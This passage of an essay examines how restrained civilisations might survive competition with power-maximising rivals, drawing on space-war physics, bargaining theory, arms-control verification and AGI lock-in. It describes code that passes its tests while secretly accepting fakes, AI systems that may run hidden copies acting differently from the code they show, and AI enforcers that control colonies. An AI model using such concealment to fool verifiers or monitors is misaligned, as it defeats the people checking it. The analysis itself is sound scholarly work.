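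Dai suggests that colonists might get around the limit by turning matter directly into energy, for instance by feeding it to small black holes and collecting the radiation. He adds that the race could last much longer if ships can cross only about ten times the usual distance between galaxies, because colonies in the middle would then always have new targets within range. How much a race would burn therefore depends largely on how quickly anyone can consume a star, which nobody can yet estimate well.

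### Whether the first settlers can keep a galaxy

Arriving first in a galaxy is worth much less if a stronger rival can take it later. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that invaders would spend more than they gained. Carlsmith says people often tell him, with a confidence that surprises him, that defence has the advantage in space. In a comment on his talk, Greenblatt put the probability that defence has the advantage in most respects at about 80%. On that basis, he guessed that letting locusts compete without any limits would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

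The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a more detailed case for defence, as described by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Millidge imagines a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. The galaxies are about 2.5 million light-years apart, as the Milky Way and Andromeda are. He considers lasers, fast projectiles and invasion fleets.

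The laser gives no warning, because nothing can arrive before its light. If an attacker could direct 10^35 watts at the Earth, it would deliver enough energy to blow the planet apart in about two milliseconds. (Wiblin's figure of a few microseconds is too short.) But light spreads as it travels. At a distance L, light of wavelength λ from a mirror of diameter D makes a spot with a radius of about

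r = 1.22λL/D

Focusing visible light onto a spot 10,000 km in radius, somewhat bigger than the Earth, from 2.5 million light-years away requires a mirror about 1.5 million km across, slightly wider than the Sun. A mirror 1,000 km across would spread the beam over a region 14 million km in radius.

An anonymous physics review of Millidge's essay, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, gives the same formula but puts the necessary mirror size at 100 billion km or more. For a spot 300 km in radius, the formula gives about 48 million km, a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A civilisation that used the energy of a whole galaxy might be able to build a mirror that large, so diffraction makes the weapon much harder to build but doesn't rule it out.

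The attacker's outdated information is a bigger obstacle. Light from the target takes 2.5 million years to reach the attacker, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to travel back. Stars move predictably enough to be hit despite the delay. But a free-floating habitat that changes its speed by one metre a second just after that light leaves will end up about 160 billion km from where the attacker expects it. Covering every place it might have reached would take about 250 trillion beam spots, each 10,000 km in radius. Millidge therefore advises a cautious civilisation to take its stars apart for fuel and live in billions of small habitats that change course at random.

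### Projectiles and invasion fleets

A projectile moving at nearly the speed of light can correct its aim on the way, so it can hit a moving habitat. It also gives the defender more time. A defender that sees the launch has L/v − L/c before the projectile arrives, where L is the distance, v is the projectile's speed and c is the speed of light. For a projectile from Andromeda, the warning is nearly 280,000 years at 0.9 times the speed of light and about 25,000 years at 0.99, so the attacker can shorten it by using more energy. An attacker might also conceal the launch, but Millidge expects a large network of sensors to find most projectiles before they hit.

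The defender only has to push the projectile off course. The objection in the anonymous review is that this takes a lot of energy, about 10^20 joules for a projectile weighing a million tonnes. But accelerating the same projectile to 0.9 times the speed of light takes about 10^26 joules, a million times as much.

The review allows the defender 4,000 seconds, the time the projectile takes to cover the last light-hour. Light from the projectile covers the same distance in 3,600 seconds, so a defender without distant sensors would have less than seven minutes to deflect it and would have to push much harder. Even if that took a hundred times more energy, deflection would use only about a ten-thousandth of the energy of the launch. An attacker could split each projectile into many small ones timed to arrive together, which might overwhelm the defender's lasers without using much more energy.

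An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. If it brakes with rockets, it must carry the fuel, and its exhaust points toward the defenders, which could give away the attack. According to the review, a magnetic sail could save fuel by dragging against the thin gas in space, but it would still glow as it slowed the ship. Any ships that got through would face an enemy with all its industry close by, while their own supplies were millions of years away.

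### The cost of being hard to hit

Only a civilisation that has already spread out and prepared has these advantages. Wiblin points out that people on a single planet have none of them, since anyone can predict where the Earth will be. Distance also helps much less within a galaxy. A projectile launched at 0.99 times the speed of light from a star four light-years away gives about 15 days of warning. The first stages of settlement are therefore the most dangerous, and a restrained party that delays building defences until it has settled a whole galaxy may never get that far.

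Hiding also has drawbacks. Greenblatt concedes that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they could not dodge fast enough. Billions of scattered habitats would waste some energy, and messages between them could take years. A civilisation that valued close company or shared thought might find this harder to accept than a locust would. Its defence could then require little energy but still sacrifice much of what it wanted to protect.

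Wiblin concludes that the universe would probably become a stable patchwork, with each galaxy belonging to whoever settled it first. Even a paperclip maximiser would not invade, because an invasion would use up more material than it could win. The argument is weaker against locusts. Carlsmith worries that they would enjoy building weapons, so the resources an invasion uses up would not deter them. They would still need to break through the restrained party's defences, but that party would have to keep devoting resources to defence for as long as the locusts could reach it.

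### Attackers who want nothing back

The calculations so far cover a rival that wants to take a galaxy and use it. Hanson allows that a rival might have the resources to destroy a colony with long-range weapons even where it lacks the resources to conquer it. A rival might use such weapons if it gains from another party's absence or hates that party's way of life.

Vacuum decay would be the most extreme weapon of this kind. Some theories in physics allow empty space to fall into a state of lower energy. If that happened anywhere, a bubble of the new state would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Greenblatt warns that even agents with few resources might be able to start one unless someone was policing every region. Based on what he has heard from well-informed people, he thinks there is about a 40% chance that this is possible.

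His 80% chance that defence has the advantage excludes vacuum decay, because nobody gains resources from it. A party that wants to survive has to consider vacuum decay too. If the two questions were independent, his figures would give a 48% chance that defence has the advantage and nobody can trigger vacuum decay. The ability to trigger it would not be enough to cause destruction, since someone would also have to want to start the decay, and would usually die in it.

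Even a bubble moving at the speed of light could never reach galaxies that the expansion of space had already carried out of its range. A party spread across enough of the universe would therefore lose only some of its settlements to a single bubble, but it could spread that far only if it had joined the race for distant galaxies early.

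## Bargaining with a rival that wants power

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both can gain by agreeing in advance on roughly the division they expect a war to produce. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such an agreement exists under very broad conditions, and asked why leaders so often fail to reach one.

Suppose a restrained party and its rival dispute 100 units. The rival has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 units and leave the rest to the winner. War is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to the rival and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to the restrained party, so both prefer any split that gives the rival between 48 and 68. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, writes p for the rival's chance of winning and d for the fraction that war destroys. As a share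 of the total, the range runs from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), and its width is always d.

A weak party can therefore get a deal, but perhaps a poor one. If the rival's chance of winning were 90%, the range would run from 72 to 92, and the party would keep between 8 and 28. Humane values also make peace easier to reach, but potentially on worse terms. At the original odds, if the party minds the deaths as much as losing another 10 units, it will accept 22 instead of 32, and the rival can ask for up to 78.

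### When each side hides its strength

Two rivals may fail to reach a deal if both are optimistic about winning a war. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects 64 units from war, but there are only 100 units to divide. In this example, no deal is acceptable to both once their estimates add up to more than 125%. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information would make the same estimate, so such a disagreement means that one of them knows something the other doesn't, or that somebody is reasoning badly.

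A weak rival gains by pretending to be strong, so the two sides can't rely on telling each other what they know. Suppose the party can't tell whether its rival would win 60% of the time or only 30%. The strong kind will keep the peace for 48 units or more, and the weak kind for 24 or more. An offer of 48 satisfies either kind and leaves the party with 52. An offer of 24 leaves it with 76 if the rival is weak, but starts a war worth 32 to the party if the rival is strong. If the two kinds are equally likely, the low offer is worth 54 on average, so a party that cares only about units will choose it and accept a 50% risk of war.

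*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a given war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. In the example, the same offer leads to peace or war depending on which kind of rival receives it.

Inspection is the obvious remedy, and it can also allow rivals to limit arms, which waste resources just as war does. But Coe and Vaynman (2020) observe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals have seldom managed to limit arms. They mainly blame monitoring, which has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers that state. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) applies the same argument to new technology such as small satellites, which can help with both inspection and espionage. If the rival's inspectors learned enough to raise its chance of winning from 60% to 75%, the least it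 would accept would rise from 48 to 60.

The problem is worse for technology with both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) points out that states want to limit costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. Inspectors who visit a shipyard to count battleships may also see every other vessel under construction. Still, rivals have reached arms agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

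Engineers have tried to build devices that reveal the answer to one question and nothing else. An information barrier measures a sealed object, compares it with a trusted warhead and displays only "yes" or "no". In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, which invites programmers to hide malicious functions in innocent-looking code, was about such a device. In the imaginary treaty Assadi describes, two states had agreed to dismantle warheads. Contestants had to write software that passed its tests but later accepted fakes, so that a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

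The winner, Linus Åkesson, wrote a program that changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the contest's partner, quoted the organiser in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* as saying the code looked "completely innocent, simple, short and readable". The contest was a simulation, and the trick might not have worked in a language that allows mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour. But Assadi adds that even then, the two sides could misunderstand what the proof had established.

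Assadi also considers zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. They might one day help a state show that its nuclear forces could survive an attack without showing where they are. The proof would still depend on honest data about real missiles. Reliable lie detectors could reveal a leader's willingness to fight, which satellites cannot observe. Today's lie detectors are not good enough, and better technology may also help liars.

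### A rival that will be stronger tomorrow

Even if neither side has secrets, the party may doubt that its rival will keep a bargain. Assadi imagines a country that receives 60% of the disputed resources, grows stronger by using them and then makes fresh demands. Suppose the 100 units are the yearly yield of some land, and the party agrees to keep 40. If the rival's share raises its chance of winning a war to 80%, war is worth only 16 a year to the party, and the rival can demand the other 84. A party that foresees this may prefer to fight at the start, when war is worth 32 a year.

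Fearon points to the Winter War of 1939. Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad, and the Finnish government refused partly because it thought he would use them to press for more. The Soviet Union attacked, and Finland lost far more land than Stalin had first asked for but kept its independence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following year. The comparison suggests the Finns were right to be afraid, though Finland was also harder to invade.

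A rival can also grow stronger without any concession. Powell considers a sudden rise in its chance of winning and assumes, in the party's favour, that the party can always hold it to the least it would accept. If the rival's chance jumps from 60% to 90%, that minimum becomes 72, and the party keeps 28. A patient party would rather fight before the jump, for 32. In general it fights if the jump, Δ, satisfies

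Δ(1 − d) > d

If d is 0.2, the jump must exceed 25 percentage points. The party fights to avoid the poor peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

Slow decline is less likely to lead to war, because the two sides can keep adjusting their agreement. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined wealth, and the party's growth rate is one percentage point a year below its rival's. The rival's chance of winning then rises by only about a quarter of a point in the first year, and takes about 133 years to go from 60% to 85%. Over that time, though, the bargaining range for the rival's share moves from 48–68 to 68–88, so the least the party might have to accept falls from 32 to 12.

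A sudden jump is most dangerous when a new technology might settle the contest permanently. According to another article in War on the Rocks, some arms agreements have rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, but an AI race that leads to a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose the rival would win 75% of the time if it attacked first, but only 45% if the party attacked first. A surprise attack is then worth 60 to the rival and 44 to the party. These add up to more than 100, so no peaceful split can remove the temptation for both. Fearon compares such rivals to two gunslingers who want peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. He doubts that this problem has often caused a war by itself. The European powers, for example, had the same weapons while they were at peace before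 July 1914. He thinks it more often narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems harder to solve.

### Deposits, treaty machines and readable code

A rising rival may want to limit its new strength, because otherwise the other side might attack while it still can. Fearon cites as an example the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let others gain some too. This works if power comes from something states can divide or hand over, such as land.

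Money might also secure a promise. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should put large sums in escrow, which they would forfeit if they broke the rules, and Assadi suggests that peace treaties could use the same method. However, the sums would have to be huge. In the example, the rival can gain 24 units a year by breaking the agreement. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, those gains are worth 480 units today, nearly five years of the land's total output. The deposit must also be held somewhere the rival cannot seize it. Software can already hold money without a bank, but someone would still have to confirm whether an army had crossed the border.

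Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", machines that the two sides build together to enforce their agreement. Assadi worries that each side may secretly sabotage the joint project, as Åkesson's program did in the contest. Such machines would also need enough power to stop the stronger side, which would make them worth capturing.

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid the problem by showing each other their code. A system could rewrite itself so that it had to keep a promise, then let its rival read the result. Assadi doubts this because, if future systems resemble large versions of today's machine learning, their code may be no easier for them to understand or alter than the human brain is for people. He allows that systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent so that others would trust them. Even then, a rival would need to know that the program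 it read is the one running and that no hidden copy will act differently.

### Stakes that nobody can divide

Some prizes cannot be divided, such as a throne that two princes both claim. If the rival would get either everything or nothing, no ordinary split between 48 and 68 is possible. Fearon thinks real disputes are seldom like this, because states can link one issue to another or add money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Where that fails, the parties can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts.

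Powell goes further and argues that indivisible stakes never explain war by themselves. A lottery that gives the rival a 60% chance of the prize is worth 60 to the rival and 40 to the party, compared with 48 and 32 from war. But if the party loses the draw, it has nothing, and fighting would still be worth 32, so it has a reason to ignore the result. The lottery therefore depends on the loser keeping its promise to accept the result, which brings back all the difficulties of enforcing promises.

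Moral rules can make a stake indivisible when money would otherwise settle the dispute. A party that refuses to surrender a village to be enslaved may also refuse to sell it or draw lots for it. It can still offer something else, such as other land, provided the rival wants the village for what it produces rather than for the pleasure of enslaving its people.

### Rivals that enjoy the war

Most power-maximisers have good reasons to bargain. Fighting loses units that a rival could have used, if it wants power as a means, or invested, if it wants to grow. A rival that maximises its long-run growth rate will also dislike gambling, because maximising that rate means valuing total wealth by its logarithm. If it has 100 more units elsewhere, it would take a certain 43 units over a 60% chance of 80, even though the gamble yields 48 on average.

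Locusts are the exception, as Carlsmith argued, and Fearon likewise excepts states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. The example shows how strong that enjoyment has to be:

| What the rival wants | Least it will accept | Most the party will concede |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run growth, with 100 units elsewhere | 42 | 68 |
| Units to use as it likes | 48 | 68 |
| Units, plus a pleasure in fighting worth 10 units | 58 | 68 |
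| Only a larger share than the party | 60 | 68 |
| Units, with those the war destroys worth as much as its own | 68 | 68 |

A rival's taste for war narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, but eliminates it only if the rival values war itself at least as much as everything the war would destroy. Carlsmith's argument is therefore right about pure locusts but too pessimistic about half-locusts, provided that half-locusts keep their word. A deal is also possible with a rival that only wants to be ahead, because the restrained party still cares about what war would destroy.

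Keeping the rival to its word may be the larger difficulty. A rival that always wants more territory will regard any border as temporary, so the party must keep spending on defence. Powell shows that this expense can cause war even without secrets or shifts in power. If the party keeps 40 units a year but must spend 10 on deterring an attack, peace leaves it with 30, which is less than the 32 a year that fighting is worth if the winner can disarm afterwards.

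Powell thinks Britain reached a similar judgement about Germany in 1939. Through the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions because they did not know how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew more confident that it could not accept the terms that would satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he did not "see any way of accommodating him". Britain's better understanding of Hitler's aims had made war more likely. The concessions had helped Britain gain that understanding, but they had also given Germany time and territory.

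### Answering threats

A rival that fears ruin less can demand more, as in Dai's button game. A party that minds deaths as much as losing 10 units is at a disadvantage against such a rival, which can push it down to 22 units. That party may also refuse to threaten the rival's cities in return.

The party could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, but it has to decide what counts as a threat. If it offers the rival 40 units, the rival does better by fighting for an expected 48, so its warning of war is true whatever the party's policy. If the rival demands 65 and the party will offer only 55, the rival would get less by carrying out its threat than by accepting the offer. Refusing makes most sense against demands like the second, which the rival makes only because it expects the party to yield.

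The party also has to know its rival's strength. If it offers only 55 when the rival's real chance of winning is 75%, the rival will fight, because it needs at least 60. The party can then expect 20 from the war, half of the 40 it would have kept by conceding 60.

Refusing a rival's demands can be worthwhile if it discourages later ones. Suppose a party that yields loses 5 units every year, while one that always refuses loses 30 whenever a rival carries out its threat. The party that refuses loses less overall if threats are carried out less than once every six years. Fearon suggests that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens may fight losing wars partly to become known as hard to subjugate. The people who die in the first war help build a reputation that benefits those who come later. A party that puts great weight on each life may find it hard to keep refusing when the rival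 has hostages, and a rival that knows this will keep taking them. Refusal also works poorly against rivals that like carrying out threats.

### Combining against the strongest

Restrained parties can improve their terms by joining forces. Suppose a rival has 60 units of military strength and two restrained parties have 20 each. Under Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of 1, either party would have a 25% chance of beating the rival alone, and the two would have a 40% chance together. With a decisiveness of 2, the chances would be 10% alone and 31% together. The alliance therefore helps more in the more decisive contest, where a weak party alone is in greater danger.

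The rival will try to split the allies. Suppose the rival holds 60 units of wealth and the two allies hold 20 each, decisiveness is 1, and war again destroys a fifth of what the fighters dispute. The rival can pay one ally 2 units to stay neutral and then press the other, which has a 25% chance of winning a war over the remaining 78 units. Fighting is worth about 16 units to that ally, so the rival can leave it with 16 and keep the other 62. The rival then has 2 units more than it started with, and the ally that took the payment faces it alone.

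A reputation for never breaking promises can be an asset in bargaining with a rival that wants power. Two parties with this reputation are hard to bribe, and each can count on the other's help. This will not make up for a large gap in strength, but it gives honest parties a reason to seek each other out before they are threatened.

Restrained parties may also ally with power-maximisers. Bostrom expects that a general war over resources would involve shifting alliances that mix agents who value things like art and friendship with agents who care only about fitness. Advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to one side and prove it, perhaps by letting others scan and control their motives. When war broke out, rival coalitions would compete to recruit uncommitted agents. Some restrained agents would strike good bargains with the coalition that eventually won, and their safety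 would be guaranteed forever because its members could no longer change sides.

Even a small party might have bargaining power. Suppose two coalitions have 45 units of strength each and the party has 10. If the party joins one coalition, that coalition's chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% with a decisiveness of 1, or to 69% with a decisiveness of 4. The party loses its bargaining power once it commits itself, so it would have to get its guarantee in the same agreement.

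A restrained agent would also have to choose the winning side, since Bostrom's argument does not help restrained agents in the losing coalition. And Bostrom has to assume that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone. But if agents could bind themselves so reliably, the two coalitions could use the same technology before the war to commit to a peaceful division. They would then fight only if something else prevented a deal, such as secrets about their strength or a taste for fighting. Bostrom calls the route through war a costly and risky detour, and prefers to create lasting common rules directly.

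## Changing the rules so that restraint stops losing

A deal protects a restrained party only from rivals who sign it, and only while they keep to it. Common rules could do more by changing which ways of life competition rewards. Agents who care only about spreading could crowd out everyone else, and Bostrom sees only two ways for a society to stop them. It can prevent such agents from arising, or it can change the conditions so that the agents it values do best.

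### Keeping power-maximisers from arising

Even if minds were copied without errors, new kinds of agent could emerge when minds learn or when someone combines parts of different minds. Prevention would work only if it stopped every new kind, because any that got through would multiply faster than its neighbours.

Bostrom argues that even perfect prevention would come too late because, he assumes, some people alive today would upload themselves, make many copies and give up leisure if that helped them spread. These people would have to disappear from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to achieve that. He therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, in cases where it imposes little burden and the harm is clear. One example is a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

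### Taxing the efficient and subsidising the rest

Bostrom rejects the complaint that changing the rewards means "helping the weak and unfit", because laws and customs already affect who prospers and therefore who counts as strong.

He does not want to favour the agents he values in every occupation. Many other agents would be harmless, and some would be useful, as other species are to people today. The rules need to restrain only agents that reduce the total resources available to the ones worth protecting.

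In the scenario of the mindless outsourcers, a government could ban renting mental faculties, but it would lose all the work that rented faculties do best. Bostrom would prefer the government to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that don't outsource. Outsourcing would continue where its returns were highest, and the government could set the tax high enough for those minds to thrive.

Bostrom gives no figures, but a simple model shows how high such a tax might have to be. Suppose the wealth of a restrained group grows at a rate g, and that of the power-maximisers around it at g + d. The government takes a fraction τ of the power-maximisers' wealth each year and gives it to the group. If the group's share of all wealth is s, both sides grow equally fast when

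g + τ(1 − s)/s = g + d − τ

which simplifies to s = τ/d. If the growth gap is one percentage point, a yearly tax of 0.1% keeps a tenth of all wealth in the group's hands, and a tax of 0.5% keeps half. The government would still have to find the taxable wealth and recognise power-maximisers who posed as members of the group.

People who care about a way of life could also pay to preserve it themselves, but Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough. First, property rights may fail, because powerful agents could seize what others own in a coup or get governments to pass laws in their favour. Restrained parties could steal too, but they are less productive, so he expects them to lose more than they gain. Second, the values of those who pay may drift over the generations. Third, each person has a reason to leave the cost to others. A compulsory tax deals well with people who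 would not pay voluntarily, but it does little about drifting values, because the government's values may drift as well.

### Selection one level up

Such a scheme slows a country's growth because it moves wealth from people who would have grown it at 3% a year to people who grow it at 2%. If the protected group holds half of all wealth, the country grows at 2.5%, while a neighbour without the scheme grows at 3%. If the two countries start equally rich, the first holds only 7.6% of their joint wealth after 500 years. A country that protects a tenth of its wealth grows at 2.9% and still holds about 38% after the same period.

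Bostrom argues that a local power can shape competition inside its borders, but unless its rules happen to maximise output, it will lose ground to powers that care only about output. Selection then acts on states instead of individuals. It may act quickly, because a government that foresees this loss may drop its policies long before its rivals overtake it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with no outside competitors, can keep such policies forever, and that it must also prevent any group inside it from overturning them.

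Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world state, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers and even a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. This broad definition makes his conclusion easier to accept but less informative. If every lasting arrangement to control competition counts as a singleton, it is true almost by definition that only a singleton can control competition lastingly.

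It also doesn't follow that a country that falls behind will lose control. Suppose a dollar of defence offsets twenty dollars of attack. After 500 years, the neighbour is about twelve times as rich as the first country but still cannot force it to change its rules, and the first country is more than 200,000 times richer than it was at the start. Bostrom would reply that the neighbour has taken resources that the first country would have put to better use. This objection applies only while there are unclaimed resources. Once everything has an owner and growth has ended, a well-defended country can keep subsidising what it values without falling further behind.

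Strong defence and an end to growth can therefore together remove the need for a singleton. Without strong defence, a richer neighbour can still invade after growth has ended. If defence is strong but growth continues, the restrained country is safe but keeps losing unclaimed resources to its rivals.

### Three ways out, and a lower bound

Assadi lists three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future, meaning a future that competition shapes into something almost nobody would have chosen. They are strong defence, a world government, and strong multilateral coordination, in which many actors jointly hold back without a government above them. He thinks it is hard to see how humanity could choose its future if all three were missing.

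States might create a world government willingly, perhaps by giving existing international bodies the power to use force. A new ideology might also unite the world. Assadi notes that someone in the year 600 wondering whether Persia or Byzantium would come to rule the whole Middle East and North Africa would have missed the rise of Islam. Or a sudden burst of growth might allow one country to conquer the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. If "similar" means the same growth relative to everyone else, the country would reach only about 76%, but that might still be enough to conquer the rest.

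Bostrom sees a long trend towards larger political units that would end in a singleton. Assadi sees the trend too, but observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny part of the time the Earth will support life.

His example of coordination without a government comes from Alanya in Turkey, where in the 1970s fishers agreed to limit the number of licences. They divided the fishing area into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They needed no outside police because they watched each other. States have had comparable success in limiting the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Competition for power is harder to control this way because states can hide weapons, whereas a fisher can easily see a boat in the wrong place.

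Coordination may become easier if people come to want the same things. Assadi suggests that better evidence might settle many political disputes, and that people who reflect long enough might arrive at similar moral views. Growing wealth might also make conflict less attractive, because an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who is already rich. But this effect depends on current human psychology, and competition favours those who always want more.

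Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

He does not argue for particular numbers. If the three factors were 60%, 60% and 50%, for example, the bound would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18, or 18%.

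Each factor depends on the one before it. If a world government forms in 40 of 100 equally likely futures, 60 remain. If strong coordination develops in 24 of those 60, 36 remain. If defence is strong in half of those 36, nothing restrains competition in the other 18.

The last factor has to describe those 36 futures rather than all 100, because the conditions affect one another. For example, strong defence makes the world harder to conquer, so it is probably less common in futures with a world government. If defence is strong in only 12 of the other 64 futures, it is weak in 70 of the 100 overall. Using that 70% in the formula would give 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 25%, which is too high.

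The true chance may be above the bound, because the three conditions only make it possible to choose the future, and a world government might be too divided or careless to do so. But the bound assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. If there is a 20% chance that this assumption is false, the 18% falls to about 14%. The bound also assumes that the list is complete. If a tenth of the remaining futures escaped in some way that Assadi has not thought of, the original 18% would fall to about 16%.

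Assadi wants to show that nobody should dismiss an evolutionary future without great confidence in at least one of the conditions, but the formula is slightly less demanding. Someone who is 80% confident of each of the three conditions, given that the earlier ones have failed, would put the probability of an evolutionary future at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. To get a figure that low by relying on only one condition, they would have to be more than 99% sure of it.

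### Enforcing the rules between the stars

A world government might lose control once people had settled around other stars. Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, argued in Nautilus in 2018 that distance would make a central government in space useless because it would respond too late, like police who arrive three weeks after a robbery. A message to the star Gliese 581 takes about 20 years, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light takes about 80.

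Bostrom suggests that the singleton give every coloniser it sends out a basic desire to obey its laws, including one requiring their descendants to share that desire. The checks on each new colony would become stricter as technology improved. They would have to improve quickly. Suppose that 1,000 colonies double in number 30 times, to about a trillion, and that in each generation every colony has one chance in a million of breaking away. More than two million would do so. If the risk halved each time the number of colonies doubled, the chance of even one colony breaking away over the whole period would be about 3%.

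The research organisation Forethought, in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), proposes a more detailed version. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI enforcer, which would stay stronger than anyone in the colony. It would let no probe leave without a copy of itself, stop wasteful racing and inspect how the colony used its computers. Colonists could also ask it to enforce contracts with people in other star systems. They would govern themselves, apart from a short list of prohibitions and perhaps some taxes.

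Forethought thinks enforcers would be needed even if no colony could conquer another. Colonies could still waste resources in a race for unclaimed stars, trigger a disaster, such as vacuum decay, that destroyed everyone else, or create suffering on an enormous scale. Strong defence makes cruelty harder to stop because it protects the colony responsible from intervention. This is a better argument for a singleton than the selection argument, since it applies even after every star has an owner.

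The proposal has serious weaknesses, most of which Forethought acknowledges. If all the enforcers shared a fault, every colony would be in danger at once. Engineers could give them different designs, but each extra design would raise the chance that at least one was faulty. The enforcers would also need to watch much of what people did. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the enforcers would enforce only the agreed list. It suggests they could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies, but this would leave no enforcers to stop cruelty within a galaxy.

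Answering these questions takes time, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying the settlement of space and restricting attempts to grab its resources. The first country or company to exploit the solar system might gain a billion times the energy Earth receives from the sun, and could then outgrow the others without fighting them. A delay would help restrained parties only if it bound everyone.

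In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that a world government may go further and ban interstellar colonies altogether. Independent colonies could undo its controls on population, capitalism and changing values, and a single group that escaped and kept expanding could cancel out all its other successes. But a civilisation that stayed at home would also be at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had expanded, which Hanson thinks could happen in roughly a billion years. Selection would then act on whole civilisations, and even a perfect singleton could lose. He is mainly forecasting a future ideological conflict, but his argument is also a strong objection to a ban on expansion.

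### Institutions that never end

Past tyrannies ended partly because rulers died, their successors wanted different things and foreign powers intervened. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all the work people do, could remove some of these limits. AGI could preserve detailed values exactly and run institutions that pursued them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

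Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could use AGI to make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and then give that AGI power over the police and the army. Copies stored in many places would protect the AGI from destruction. Officials could reload the original AGI to check that its successors were still faithful to the constitution as they learned and changed. Two countries could use the same method to bind themselves to a treaty, provided that each could verify the goals of the other's AGI.

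The same technology that could protect a restrained way of life forever could also protect a dictator. Forethought imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator might not need to spy on the population, because most of it could be artificial minds designed to approve of the regime.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks a global tyranny would also be more stable than earlier ones because there would be no outside world to compare it with. Ordinary dictatorships have to tolerate some new ideas to keep up with their neighbours, but a world government could stop all change without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks this would make it more secure, since a ban on every change is easier to enforce than a ban on only the dangerous ones.

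Hanson also worries that a world government without competitors might decay with age, as animals, firms, legal systems and software all seem to do. If he is right, a global tyranny might eventually collapse, but so might a global system that protected restrained parties. Institutions run by AGI might avoid this decay, but then bad rules would last as long as good ones.

A federation might reduce the danger. Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* responds to the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who fears that expansion into space will lead to totalitarian government and wars between planets. It suggests giving the United Nations more responsibility for space or creating a world space agency, and eventually setting up federal government within and between planets. Member states could then try different laws and copy the ones that worked. But the federation would need enough power to stop its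 strongest member, and whoever controlled that power could misuse it.

### Stopping newcomers before they do harm

Carlsmith thinks that a society threatened by locusts risks letting ruthless values spread if it has too little control, and risks tyranny if it has too much. Too much control could also bring the faults he associates with guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out and grow lazy. Control would have to begin early, because locusts might be unstoppable once they had grown strong. Carlsmith compares such early control to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

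A government that acts this early punishes people for what they might become. The case for acting is strongest when someone is deliberately building agents whose only goal is to expand, and much weaker against a religious movement with large families or a colony with unusual politics. Most newcomers would never have done any harm, and once the government has suppressed them, nobody can find out which ones would have.

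A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested banning only the values of locusts. Carlsmith agreed that a short list of forbidden values would make the problem easier, but said someone would first have to check for other ways that agents with decent values might lose, such as by refusing to lie. A law would also have to draw a line between an ambitious company and a locust, since agents can become locust-like by degrees.

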